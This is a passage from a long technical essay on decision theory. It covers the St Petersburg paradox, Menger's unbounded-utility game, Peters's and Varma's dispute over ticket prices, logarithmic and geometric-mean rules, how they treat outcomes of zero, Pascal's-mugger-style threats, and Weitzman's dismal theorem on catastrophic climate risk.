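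Bernoulli added that the price someone should pay for the game differs slightly from its worth to them once they have it. A player with ten ducats should pay at most about 2.88 for a ticket, but if given one, they should not sell it for less than about 3.04. Buying the ticket leaves them poorer when the coin lands heads early, and the logarithm gives extra weight to outcomes in which they are poorer. The difference hardly matters here, but it is central to a later dispute.

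Bernoulli's paper also quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested two similar solutions. One puts an upper limit on utility by treating every prize above 2^24 ducats, about 17 million, as no better than 2^24, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. The other averages the square roots of the prizes, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats but leaves utility without an upper limit.

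### Menger's faster prizes

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that a different set of prizes makes the expected logarithm of wealth infinite. In his game, as described in *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011), the coin tossing is the same, but a player with wealth W wins W·exp(2^n) − W if the first heads comes on toss n. If the ticket is free, the player ends up with W·exp(2^n), so the logarithm of their wealth rises by 2^n.

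| First heads on toss | Probability | Final wealth as a multiple of W | Gain in the logarithm | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 5 × 10^444 | 1,024 | 1 |

The expected gain is

Σ 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite.

The same method produces a gamble with infinite expected utility for any utility function without an upper limit. For each n, the gamble offers a prize with a utility of at least 2^n, with probability 2^(−n). For a square-root utility function, prizes that quadruple with each toss are enough. Menger concluded that utility functions must be bounded. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, agrees that only a bounded function avoids the paradox, and regards the other proposed solutions as disguised attempts to justify a bound.

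One problem with an infinite expected logarithm is that the agent prefers a single gamble, Menger's game, to every sure sum, whereas a fanatic needs a bigger prize to give up a bigger sure good. Making the game less likely doesn't help, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it has an infinite expected logarithm.

The agent should also prefer the gamble to any prize they have already won from it. Suppose the first heads comes on the fourth toss and makes them 8.9 million times richer. If they can then hand back all their winnings and play again, they should, even though half of all games end on the first toss and pay far less. The same is true after any other result, because every result is finite, so an agent who can always play again never keeps a prize.

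While the agent holds a ticket, ordinary decisions don't change their expected logarithm. It would still be infinite if they gave away 99% of their savings. To distinguish that from keeping the savings, they would need a way to compare infinite expected values, such as the hyperreal numbers mentioned earlier.

The game also shows that a logarithmic agent needs more scepticism when there are many possible prizes than when there is a single promise. The chance of ending up with at least y times W, where y is one of the game's multiples, is 2/ln y. The previous section found that a credence falling like 1/ln y stops a mugger from gaining anything by making a single promise larger. But Menger's game offers infinitely many prizes at about those odds, and each adds the same amount to the expected log value, which is therefore infinite.

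### Peters's objection

The physicist Ole Peters argues that Menger counted the utility gained from the prizes but ignored the utility lost by paying for the ticket. Paying a price P out of wealth W lowers the logarithm of wealth by ln(W/(W − P)). The expected gain from an unlimited game is infinite, but this loss also grows towards infinity as P approaches W.

The comparison Peters uses comes from Bernoulli's paper. Under Bernoulli's criterion, a ticket with prize D is worth buying if

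E[ln((W + D)/W)] > ln(W/(W − P))

To see which infinity wins, Peters limits Menger's game to n tosses and has the lottery return the ticket price if no heads has appeared by then. The expected gain from the prizes is now n. Setting n equal to ln(W/(W − P)) gives the highest acceptable price:

P = W(1 − e^(−n))

With three tosses, this is 95% of the player's wealth, and with ten it is 99.995%. It never reaches 100%, however many tosses the lottery allows. Peters therefore concludes that the loss from buying the ticket dominates, and that the player should never pay their whole wealth.

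If Peters is right, some standard summaries of Menger are wrong. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that the player would pay any finite amount to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes a game with prizes of 10^(2^n) dollars as worth any amount of money to someone with logarithmic utility.

Peters also thinks Menger misjudged the game's risk when he wrote that no normal person would risk their total fortune on it. The smallest prize is W(e² − 1), or about 6.39 times the player's wealth, so someone who spends everything they have on a ticket is certain to finish with more than six times their original wealth.

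#### Counting net wealth

This last point also counts against Bernoulli's criterion, because a player who follows it will turn down a certain profit. The criterion measures the gain from the prizes as if the ticket were free, and the loss from the ticket as if there were no prizes. Peters points out in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that someone who followed it would not buy a dollar for a dollar. Or suppose an agent with 100 units can pay 40 for a guaranteed 50. The prize adds ln(150/100) ≈ 0.405 and the price subtracts ln(100/60) ≈ 0.511, so the agent refuses a certain profit of 10 units.

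The logarithmic rule uses the agent's final wealth, after paying the price and receiving the prize. Pierre-Simon Laplace made this correction in 1814 without comment. Bernoulli himself used net wealth in the equation for the price of the St Petersburg game.

In Menger's game, a player who pays P ends up with W·exp(2^n) − P. If P is below W·e², or about 7.39W, every outcome leaves the player with something, and the expected logarithm is still infinite. The player should therefore buy at any such price, borrowing if necessary. At exactly W·e², there is a 50% chance of ending with nothing. The expected logarithm then combines minus infinity from that outcome with plus infinity from the others, so it is undefined.

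Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, give the general result that a logarithmic agent never pays more than its wealth plus the smallest prize, however large the other prizes are. They regard this as a qualitative difference from maximising expected value, which puts no limit on the price when the expected prize is infinite.

The corrected criterion makes the agent much bolder, as Peters acknowledges. Under it, even if the game stops after ten tosses, the agent should pay so close to 7.39W that heads on the first toss, which happens half the time, leaves them with about one 60-millionth of their original wealth. Peters, who defends the logarithm as a measure of long-run growth, replies that the calculation assumes the agent can repeat such games as often as they like. He thinks mathematics cannot settle what to do about a once-in-a-lifetime offer.

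### Samuelson's two prices

Jayanth Varma, a finance professor, replied to Peters in a 2011 blog post, *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities*. Varma agreed that a logarithmic agent would pay only a finite price for Menger's game, but pointed out that the agent would prefer the game to a sure trillion dollars.

Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, bases the reply on a distinction that the economist Paul Samuelson drew in 1977. Samuelson defined two prices for a game with prizes X₁, X₂, … One is f, the most a player would pay for it:

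U(W) = Σ 2^(−i) U(W − f + Xᵢ)

The other is f\*, the sure sum that would make the player as well off as getting the game for free:

U(W + f\*) = Σ 2^(−i) U(W + Xᵢ)

In the original game, the player with ten ducats has f ≈ 2.88 and f\* ≈ 3.04. In Menger's game, the risk of ruin limits f, but f\* involves no payment and therefore no risk of ruin, so no finite sum is large enough. The table gives the prices as multiples of the player's wealth, using Peters's rule that the lottery refunds the ticket if the game reaches its limit without heads.

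| Most tosses | Highest price, Bernoulli's criterion | Highest price, net wealth | Sure sum as good as a free ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 7.37 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7.39 | 147 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 7.39 | 22,025 |
| No limit | any price below 1 | any price below 7.39 | no finite sum |

Varma notes that Menger never claimed anyone would pay an infinite price. According to Samuelson, Bernoulli and Menger were mostly asking about f\*, and Menger knew that f is smaller than f\* when utility is concave (each extra unit adds less than the one before). On this reading, Menger's proof has no mathematical error.

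Peters is right that an infinite expected gain does not imply that the agent would pay any amount. Economists who described Menger's result that way overlooked the logarithm's fall towards minus infinity at zero. But Varma is right about the proof, because that fall does not limit the value of a free ticket and so does not answer Menger's argument against unbounded utility.

The limit on the price does not make the agent cautious in any ordinary sense. Menger complained that no sane person would risk even a considerable part of their wealth on the original game. His own game illustrates the agent's lack of caution poorly because its smallest prize is so large. Suppose instead that the lottery pays nothing unless the first ten tosses are all tails, and follows Menger's prizes from the eleventh toss on. The chance of winning anything is now 1 in 1,024. Each toss from the eleventh on still adds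 1 to the expected logarithm, so the total is still infinite as long as a losing player has something left, and the agent should pay any price short of everything they own.

Even if the game stops after the twentieth toss, the agent should still pay more than 99.99% of their wealth to play, though they will almost certainly get nothing back. The largest prize would multiply their wealth by a number with about 455,000 digits. The price is finite because the agent's wealth is finite, and the logarithm keeps them from paying only the last tiny fraction of it.

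The proof shows that if utility has no upper limit, some possible gamble is better than every sure sum. Menger's conclusion that utility *must* be bounded, though, also needs the premise that no acceptable decision rule can have this consequence. Someone could accept the consequence, or deny that a rule has to handle every gamble we can describe.

### Could anyone offer such a game?

Peters and Gell-Mann take the second of these routes. They argue that money and other physical quantities are limited, so any amount that could exist has finite utility even if the utility function has no upper bound. They therefore see no need to limit utility as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related point by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is lying because they are pretending to have an unlimited bank.

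Suppose the bank in Menger's game can multiply the player's wealth by at most 10^100 and pays nothing for runs of tails that would require more. It can then cover only seven tosses, because the eighth prize would multiply the player's wealth by about 10^111. The expected gain in the logarithm falls from infinity to 7, so a free ticket is as good as a sure gain of about 1,096 times the player's wealth. Raising the limit to 10^200 lets the bank cover only one more toss, which adds one unit to the expected logarithmic gain.

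Varma dismisses physical limits as too easy an answer, since the puzzle is about the logic of the game. That seems fair if the question is whether the logarithmic rule can rank every conceivable gamble. Limits matter a great deal for deciding how to act, but the agent has to be certain of them, as with the ceiling on a mugger's prizes. If the agent's credence that the bank can cover the prize for toss n falls no faster than 1/n, the expected gain is still infinite, because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

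### Gambles with a finite mean

Some economists were reluctant to give up unbounded utility. In 1974 T. M. Ryan complained that Menger's requirement seemed to rule out many of the most convenient utility functions, including the logarithm. Arrow, who had accepted Menger's argument, replied that economists could keep some of them by considering only gambles whose expected payoff is finite.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) states Arrow's result that every gamble with a finite expected payoff has a finite expected utility if the utility function is increasing, concave and bounded below.

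Concavity provides the ceiling. A concave curve never rises above any of its tangent lines. For the logarithm, the tangent at a point m gives

ln x ≤ ln m + (x − m)/m

If we set m equal to the gamble's mean, E[x], and average both sides, the last term disappears. The result is a case of Jensen's inequality:

E[ln x] ≤ ln E[x]

So any gamble with an expected logarithm of plus infinity, including Menger's, must have an infinite mean. The reverse is not true, since the St Petersburg game has an infinite mean but a finite expected logarithm.

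Later work built similar restrictions into the foundations of expected utility theory. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives consistency conditions on preferences that guarantee a finite expected utility for every gamble under consideration without requiring a bounded utility function. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) uses a condition called truncation-continuity to remove the boundedness requirement from Savage's version of the theory.

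Restricting the gambles in this way has two weaknesses. First, an agent can ignore a strange lottery but cannot always choose which probability distributions their evidence supports, and some of those may have infinite means. Second, the restriction does not prevent fanaticism, because any gamble with finitely many finite prizes has a finite mean and is therefore still allowed. This includes the lottery that stops after twenty tosses and any mugger's promise of a single finite prize.

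Arrow's result also requires utility to be bounded below, and the logarithm is not. Millner notes that within the CRRA family, only functions with risk aversion below 1 satisfy the conditions. A gamble with a finite mean can therefore still have an expected logarithm of minus infinity if there is a chance of ending with nothing.

A gamble can have an expected log value of minus infinity even if it always leaves the agent with some wealth. In a reversed version of Menger's game, the agent's wealth falls from W to W·exp(−2^n) when the first heads comes on toss n. The best result leaves them with 13.5% of their wealth, and the mean is about 7.2%. Each possible value of n contributes −1 to the expected change in log wealth, so the expected change is minus infinity. An agent with square-root utility would find this gamble as good as keeping about 4.8% of their wealth for certain, but a logarithmic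 agent would rather keep any fixed fraction, however small.

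## Why does any chance of zero count as infinitely bad?

A single outcome of exactly zero, at any positive probability, brings the expected logarithm down to minus infinity, whereas the reversed version of Menger's game needs infinitely many ever-worse outcomes to do so.

Take a gamble that yields M units with probability 1 − q and a much smaller amount, δ, with probability q. Its expected logarithm is

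E[ln x] = (1 − q) ln M + q ln δ

As δ shrinks towards zero, the first term stays fixed, while the second falls without limit because q is a fixed positive number and ln δ has no lower bound. A smaller q makes the second term fall more slowly, but it still falls without limit. At δ = 0 the sum is minus infinity, and adding further outcomes doesn't change that as long as their total contribution is finite.

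The geometric mean of the same gamble is

G = M^(1−q) × δ^q

When δ = 0, the last factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. In the forum post *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?*, Harwood finds the product more intuitive than the logarithm because ln 0 is undefined, whereas 0^q is 0.

Suppose an agent must choose between one unit for certain and a gamble that pays 10^100 units but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving the agent with zero. The sure unit has a geometric mean of 1 and the gamble has a geometric mean of 0, so the agent takes the unit. Raising the prize to 3^^^^3 or cutting the risk to one in 10^100 would not change the agent's choice.

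Any chance of zero counts as infinitely bad because the rule trades off ratios. If the bad outcome has probability q, the good outcome must grow by a factor of 2^(q/(1−q)) to make up for each halving of the bad one. When q is one in a trillion, that is an increase of less than a ten-billionth of one per cent. But no finite number of halvings takes a positive amount to zero, and the agent requires this increase for every halving, so no finite good outcome can make up for a chance of zero.

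The same is true of every utility function with relative risk aversion of 1 or more. Millner adds that this depends only on risk aversion at very low consumption. A utility function could be almost a straight line above one cent and still make any chance of zero consumption infinitely bad.

### The break in continuity

The continuity axiom of expected utility theory requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be two units, B one unit and C zero. A mixture that gives A with probability p has a geometric mean of 2^p × 0^(1−p). This is 0 for every p below 1 and jumps to 2 at p = 1, so it never equals 1, the value of B. If C were a millionth of a unit instead, a mixture with about a 95% chance of A would be exactly as good as B.

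Breaking the axiom isn't obviously unreasonable. In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) retell an example from Kenneth Arrow. Most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. Expected utility theory implies that they should also prefer five cents with some tiny risk of death to two cents with no risk, which Arrow said would seem "outrageous at first blush".

They also report an experiment with larger sums. Sixty-four members of a research centre in quantitative economics said in 1998 whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of them lethal, for a hypothetical million francs (€152,450). Thirty-three refused. When the centre's members answered the same question in 2009, 77 of 120 refused. On the usual expected utility calculation, each person who refused in 1998 valued their life at more than €152 trillion, about seven times the world's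 annual output at the time.

I don't think these answers do much for the logarithmic rule, though.

Someone who turns down one sum at one set of odds might accept a larger sum or better odds, but if death is the zero outcome, the rule forbids accepting any sum for any chance of death. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that people who refused may have focused on the frightening outcome and disregarded its probability, which would explain their answers without justifying them. One person who first refused but later accepted said they took much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards. Chanel and Chichilnisky's own decision theory gives extra weight to rare catastrophes, but it still allows a low enough chance of death if the other outcomes are good enough.

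In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson describes an everyday case in which someone crosses a road again to pick up a £5 note, at some small risk of being killed by a car. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that the fact that people take such risks doesn't show that refusing them would be unreasonable. They also consider the objection that repeated refusals add up to a large loss. A million refusals of a dollar, each to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster, cost a million dollars and avoid a total risk of one in a million. They answer that a refusal can be reasonable as an isolated decision even if refusing every time would be a bad policy. A defender of the logarithmic rule can't use this answer, because the rule is a policy that requires refusing every time.

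The rule also stops allowing ordinary trade-offs between risks at a strange point, zero. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss the philosopher Larry Temkin's series of yearly incomes, which starts above $1 million and falls a dollar at a time to nothing. They show that if we accept ordinary trade-offs at every step, a few further principles commit us to risking the worst income for a small gain. They prefer to refuse the trade-off where the series crosses from satisfactory to unsatisfactory incomes, although that line is vague.

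The logarithmic agent instead makes ordinary trade-offs down to $1 and treats losing the last dollar as infinitely bad. It would choose a certain income of $1 a year over a gamble that pays $1 million a year but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying $0. Most people who dread destitution would count $1 a year as destitution too.

Stefánsson constructs a consistent set of conditions under which an agent never risks a catastrophe for a marginal improvement but will risk one for a large enough improvement. Stefánsson finds it too extreme to refuse the risk no matter how large the possible improvement, but the logarithmic rule requires this refusal when the catastrophe is an outcome of zero.

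### Ties and undefined values

Any chance of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so all options with such a chance rank equally. A one-in-a-trillion chance of zero is therefore as bad as getting zero for certain.

Suppose an agent draws a ball from an urn and has a 1% chance of drawing one that leaves it with zero. Any other ball pays 100 units under the first option and one unit under the second. The first option is never worse and almost always pays 100 times as much, yet the agent is indifferent between them and could swap the first for the second with nothing in return.

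As Harwood notes, the problem spreads to every real decision if the agent follows the common advice never to assign a probability of zero to anything that might happen. Every option then carries some chance of zero, so they all tie, and the agent has no reason to look before crossing the road, despite its infinite aversion to zero.

Adding an infinitely valuable prize, such as a free ticket for Menger's game, makes the comparison undefined instead of a tie, because plus infinity and minus infinity have no defined sum. If the two extremes are approached gradually, the result depends on how fast each is approached. An even chance of a tiny amount δ or a huge amount M has a geometric mean of √(δM). As δ shrinks to zero, this mean stays at 1 if M equals 1/δ, grows without limit if M equals 1/δ², and falls to zero if M equals 1/√δ.

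Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "infinity-obsessed" if it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above every certain finite payoff. The logarithmic rule is also infinity-obsessed when there is no risk of zero. If an agent gives some credence to both zero and an infinite payoff whichever option it chooses, the rule can't rank its options, even as tied.

### Harwood's repair

Harwood suggests replacing zero with a small positive number ε, comparing two options by the ratio of their geometric means, and letting ε shrink towards zero. Harwood admits that this workaround is a bit hacky.

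Let option A have a probability p_A of zero, and let R_A be the product of its other outcomes, each raised to its probability. Define p_B and R_B in the same way for option B. The ratio is then

G_A/G_B = ε^(p_A − p_B) × R_A/R_B

If A has the smaller chance of zero, the exponent of ε is negative, so the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, and the agent prefers A however good B's other outcomes are. If the two chances are equal, the factor containing ε is 1 and the comparison depends only on R_A and R_B. The agent therefore follows a lexical rule, first minimising the probability of zero and using the logarithm only to break exact ties.

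| Chance of zero | Outcome otherwise | Geometric mean | Rank under the lexical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1st |
| 1 in a trillion | 10^100 | 0 | 2nd |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 3rd |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 4th |
| certain | – | 0 | 5th |

This removes the ties, and the agent no longer swaps 100 units for one. Continuity still fails, because the agent still prefers one unit for certain to every mixture of two units and zero.

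Fair division theory has a similar repair. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) studies how to share out indivisible goods by maximising the product of everyone's utilities. If three people share two paintings, someone always gets nothing, so the product is zero however the paintings are divided. The paper's method first finds a largest group of people who can all get something of value, then maximises the product within that group.

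The repair is harmless there for two reasons that don't carry over to gambles. First, Caragiannis and colleagues regard the all-zero case as highly unlikely in practice, whereas an agent that rules nothing out faces it in every decision. Second, the number of people who get something is a whole number, so many allocations tie on the first criterion and are then ranked by the product, whereas probabilities can differ by any amount. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz raise this objection to lexical rules in general. They argue that even if the only possible outcomes are life and death, the *chance* of death varies continuously, and the slightest difference in it overrides everything else.

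Suppose option A has a 1% chance of zero and otherwise pays one unit. Option B otherwise pays 10^100 units, but its chance of zero is higher by 10^−30. The lexical rule picks A. It would still pick A if B's prize were any larger finite number. With a fixed ε in place of zero, B would win unless ε were below about 10^(−10^32), so the verdict comes entirely from taking the limit. (Stopping at some positive ε amounts to putting a floor under utility, which is a different repair.)

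In practice, the logarithm's values for amounts above zero would hardly ever affect a choice. Almost any choice, such as which route to take to work, slightly changes the chance of ending with nothing, and the agent would have to choose based on that difference, even though nobody can estimate such probabilities to thirty decimal places.

The repair also leaves open how to treat infinite prizes. If option B offers a chance of Menger's game, its geometric mean is infinite for every positive ε, so comparing the ratio ranks B above A however small ε becomes. But the lexical rule ranks B below A if B's chance of zero is even slightly higher. The two versions of the repair give the same ranking only when the nonzero outcomes have a finite expected logarithm.

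### Near-certain losses

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts and that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, and an agent whose preferences violate continuity is vulnerable to something close to one.

Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 100 units, except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of paying zero. If a trader offers one unit for certain in exchange, the agent accepts, and almost certainly ends up 99 units worse off. The agent would accept the same trade if the chance of zero were a million times smaller. As that chance shrinks, the trade gets arbitrarily close to giving away 99 units for nothing.

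The usual reply is that this is close to a money pump but isn't one. A true money pump leaves the agent worse off in every possible case, by its own standards. Here the trade saves the agent from zero in one case, and the agent cares about that case more than all the others. People who insure their houses also expect to lose money on average. The agent's insurance is odd because the premium it will pay doesn't fall as the risk falls.

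Whether that is irrational depends on whether one outcome can be infinitely worse than another. If it can, we should expect the premium to stay fixed; otherwise, the preference is mistaken even if no trader exploits it. The exploitation argument shows vividly what an agent can lose by violating continuity, but it seems unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts infinite differences in value. The ties in the unrepaired rule are harder to defend, because they permit swaps that can never help the agent.

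### Is avoiding zero as bad as chasing vast gains?

Harwood observes that someone who pays Pascal's mugger also accepts a near-certain loss, and that people don't usually call this a money pump. Expected-value maximisers are fanatical about pursuing high utility, and geometric maximisers about avoiding zero. Harwood finds these failings symmetrically unappealing and thinks neither rule is better in this respect.

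Both rules accept a near-certain loss because of a very unlikely outcome. An expected-value maximiser will give up a sure unit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of two trillion units, and a geometric maximiser will give up 10^100 units to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of zero. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) find a related pair of failings in expected-utility maximisers who control a growth process over a long horizon. Unrealistic fears of ruin keep these agents from extraordinary wealth, and unrealistic hopes of such wealth lead them to make choices that almost surely disappoint.

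But the symmetry fails if we hold the outcomes fixed and lower the probability. The expected-value maximiser stops pursuing the two trillion units once the chance of winning falls below one in two trillion, and a mugger then has to promise more. The geometric maximiser remains just as determined to avoid zero at any probability above nil, even one in 10^1000. Its attitude is better compared to infinity obsession, which an expected-value maximiser displays only if some prize is infinitely good.

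A known ceiling on prizes also limits how far an agent will go in pursuit of gains. The aversion to zero has no such limit unless the agent is certain that zero can't happen. And zero is a much more realistic possibility than 3^^^^3 happy lives, because people do go bankrupt and die.

The geometric maximiser has both failings. It treats any chance of zero as infinitely bad, and it is still fanatical about gains whenever zero is impossible.

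An advantage of the logarithmic rule is that someone who follows it always keeps something, whereas a fanatic about gains may lose everything. But the amount kept can be arbitrarily small. The rule ranks a sure billionth of a unit above a gamble that almost certainly yields 10^100 units but has some chance of yielding zero. On balance, the aversion to exact zero seems worse than an expected-value maximiser's fanaticism about finite gains, because the aversion applies however small the chance of zero is.

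### Threats of exact zero

A mugger who understands the logarithmic rule should therefore make threats instead of promises. Suppose the agent has wealth w and believes that if it refuses to pay c, the mugger will, with positive probability q, reduce its wealth to exactly zero, while paying removes all risk of zero. Refusing has an expected logarithm of minus infinity. Paying gives ln(w − c), which is finite for any c below w. So the agent should pay any amount less than w, however small q is.

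The mugger only has to threaten to leave the agent with zero, with no need for arrow notation or cosmic-scale magic powers. Suppose an agent with $50,000 thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger will carry out the threat. The agent would pay at most 77 cents to avoid a threat to leave it with one cent, but $49,999.99 to avoid a threat to take the last cent as well.

The calculation assumes that paying makes the agent completely safe. If the agent might still end up with zero for some other reason, such as an accident or another mugger, then paying also has an expected logarithm of minus infinity. The two options tie, so the threat gives the agent no reason to pay. But the same tie also leaves the agent with no reason to avoid any other danger.

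Under the lexical repair, the threat works again if paying lowers the *total* probability of zero. Let r be the chance of zero from other causes if the agent refuses, and r′ the chance if it pays. If we treat the threat as a separate small risk, the agent pays when r′ is less than about r + q. If the mugger wants most of the agent's savings, r′ may well be larger than r, since a person with no savings is more exposed to illness, debt and bad luck. When q is one in a trillion, an increase of two in a trillion in those other risks would make the agent refuse. The agent should also consider whether paying would attract more muggers, or whether someone might punish those who pay. The size of the payment matters only if it affects the chance of zero, so the agent would give up any luxury that didn't affect it.

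## What if outcomes come close to zero without reaching it?

An agent who follows the logarithmic rule will accept a small chance of a near-total loss in exchange for a modest gain. If a gamble has a 1% chance of wiping out 99.9999% of the agent's wealth, a 15% gain in the other 99% of cases is enough to compensate, because the good outcome only has to multiply wealth by (10^6)^(0.01/0.99) ≈ 1.15. An agent with γ = 2, whose utility function −1/x is bounded above, refuses the gamble however large the gain.

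| Share of wealth left in the bad 1% of cases | Gain needed otherwise, √x | Gain needed otherwise, ln x | Gain needed otherwise, −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 1/50 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 98% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.0% | 15% | no gain is enough |
| 10^−100 | 2.0% | 924% | no gain is enough |
| nothing | 2.0% | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

An agent with utility −1/x refuses the gamble, however large the possible gain, if the share left after a loss is no larger than the probability of that loss, here 1%. A logarithmic agent refuses regardless of the gain only if the loss would leave nothing.

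Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, uses gambles like these to argue that the logarithm is nearly the only sensible member of the CRRA family. To keep the sums realistic, Levy takes one cent as the smallest possible wealth and $10^15, roughly the whole world's wealth, as the largest. An agent with γ above 1.15 would rather have $1 for certain than an even chance of one cent or all the wealth in the world. An agent with γ below 0.75 would turn down a sure $10 million for a 1% chance of all the wealth in the world and a 99% chance of $1. Levy thinks very few people, if any, would make either choice.

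The logarithmic agent does well on the first gamble, giving up the sure dollar if the prize is above $100, the top of the range Levy expects from most people. It does less well on the second, where it values a 1% chance of owning all the wealth in the world at $1.41 and so would rather have $2 for certain. Someone with only two dollars would presumably risk one of them for that chance. The upper limit of 1.15 on γ also depends on the one-cent minimum wealth. If wealth could fall to a millionth of a dollar, the same reasoning would rule out any γ above 1.05.

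### The dismal theorem

The best-known result about near-zero outcomes is the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman named and proved while studying climate change. It says that an agent may be willing to pay an unlimited price for a little certainty about the future (Weitzman 2007, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*).

The model has two periods, the present and a future one or two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption c is uncertain. The agent has a CRRA utility function and can give up some consumption now to add a small sure amount to whatever the future brings. The value of that addition depends on marginal utility, which is c^(−γ). Writing y for ln c, the price per unit is

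E[M] = β × E[c^(−γ)] = β × E[e^(−γy)]

where β, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future utility.

If y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the price is β × exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²), which is finite. Weitzman notes that thousands of articles and books rely on formulas of this kind. But in practice nobody knows s, and the agent has to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. In Weitzman's loose analogy, s plays the part of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. The argument then runs as follows:

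1. The agent starts with a prior for s that falls as a power of s, such as 1/s. Statisticians use such priors to express ignorance of a quantity's scale.
2. The n observations make large values of s less likely, but their probability still falls only as a power of s.
3. To predict y, the agent averages over all the values that s might have. The result is no longer a normal distribution but a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. For very bad values of y, the density falls like |y|^(−(n+k)), where k is the power in the prior.
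4. Marginal utility at those values grows like e^(γ|y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite.

With ten observations and the prior 1/s, the chance of an outcome ten estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 1.3 million. If the agent knew s, the chance would be about 1 in 10^23. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law no matter how many there are. The theorem also does not require a normal distribution. It holds even if y has a worst possible value for each s, provided that s has no known limit.

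Weitzman concluded that anyone doing an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change should have to explain why the fat tail doesn't matter. The published version, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), adds rough estimates that warming two centuries from now has a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. The mathematics also applies to other catastrophes. Weitzman listed asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems, among others, but felt that climate change was the most critical case.

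Much of the mathematics was older than Weitzman's argument. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, had shown that small changes in the assumed distribution can determine whether a CRRA agent's expected utility exists. The statistical half of the argument, that uncertainty about scale produces power-law tails, came from a 1999 result by Schwarz. Millner credits Weitzman with combining the two results and seeing what they might mean for climate policy.

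### A finite loss with an infinite price

The theorem covers every γ above zero, including the logarithm. A logarithmic agent facing Weitzman's future would therefore pay an infinite price per unit for the first tiny amount of guaranteed consumption, even though it assigns that future an ordinary, finite value.

*On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2011) sets out Geweke's result. For any γ other than 1, expected utility depends on E[e^((1−γ)y)], where y is log consumption, and this expectation isn't finite when y has a Student-t distribution. If γ is above 1, the lower tail makes expected utility minus infinity. If γ is below 1, the upper tail makes it plus infinity. At γ = 1, which is log utility, expected utility depends only on the mean of y, which is finite for a Student-t distribution with at least two degrees of freedom.

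In Weitzman's model, the mean of log consumption is μ whatever the value of s. So a logarithmic agent that doesn't know s still finds the uncertain future exactly as good as a sure consumption of e^μ. But an agent that is even slightly more risk-averse, with γ = 1.0001, would value the same future at minus infinity.

Even when the expected loss from a risk is finite, the present consumption a logarithmic agent would give up per unit of a sure addition to future consumption can grow without limit as the addition shrinks. For example, let c be future consumption as a fraction of today's. With probability 99%, c is 1. With probability 1%, a catastrophe divides it by e^L, where L is at least 10 and exceeds any larger number ℓ with probability (10/ℓ)³. Even the mildest catastrophe leaves only 1/22,000 of today's consumption. L averages 15, so E[ln c] is −0.15, which is as bad as a certain loss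 of 14%. The table shows how much present consumption the agent would give up for various sure additions to the future if it cares equally about both periods.

| Sure addition, as a share of today's consumption | Most the agent would pay, as a share of today's consumption | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^−9 | 1.3% | 6 million |
| 4 × 10^−44 | 0.05% | 10^40 |
| 5 × 10^−435 | 0.0005% | 10^429 |

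As the purchase gets smaller, the price per unit rises without limit, but the total price approaches zero. The theorem's infinite price is the limit of the last column. But an agent with γ = 2 has a real problem. Each addition in the table raises its expected utility from minus infinity to a finite number, so it would pay any share of its present consumption below 100% for even the smallest one.

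Cato (2020), in *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem*, uses a simple discrete distribution to bring out the theorem's likeness to the St Petersburg game. A coin-tossing version is easy to construct. If the first heads comes on toss n, future consumption is 2^(−n). The marginal utility of a logarithmic agent, 1/c, is then 2^n, so it doubles with each toss just as the prizes do in the original game, and

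E[1/c] = Σ 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

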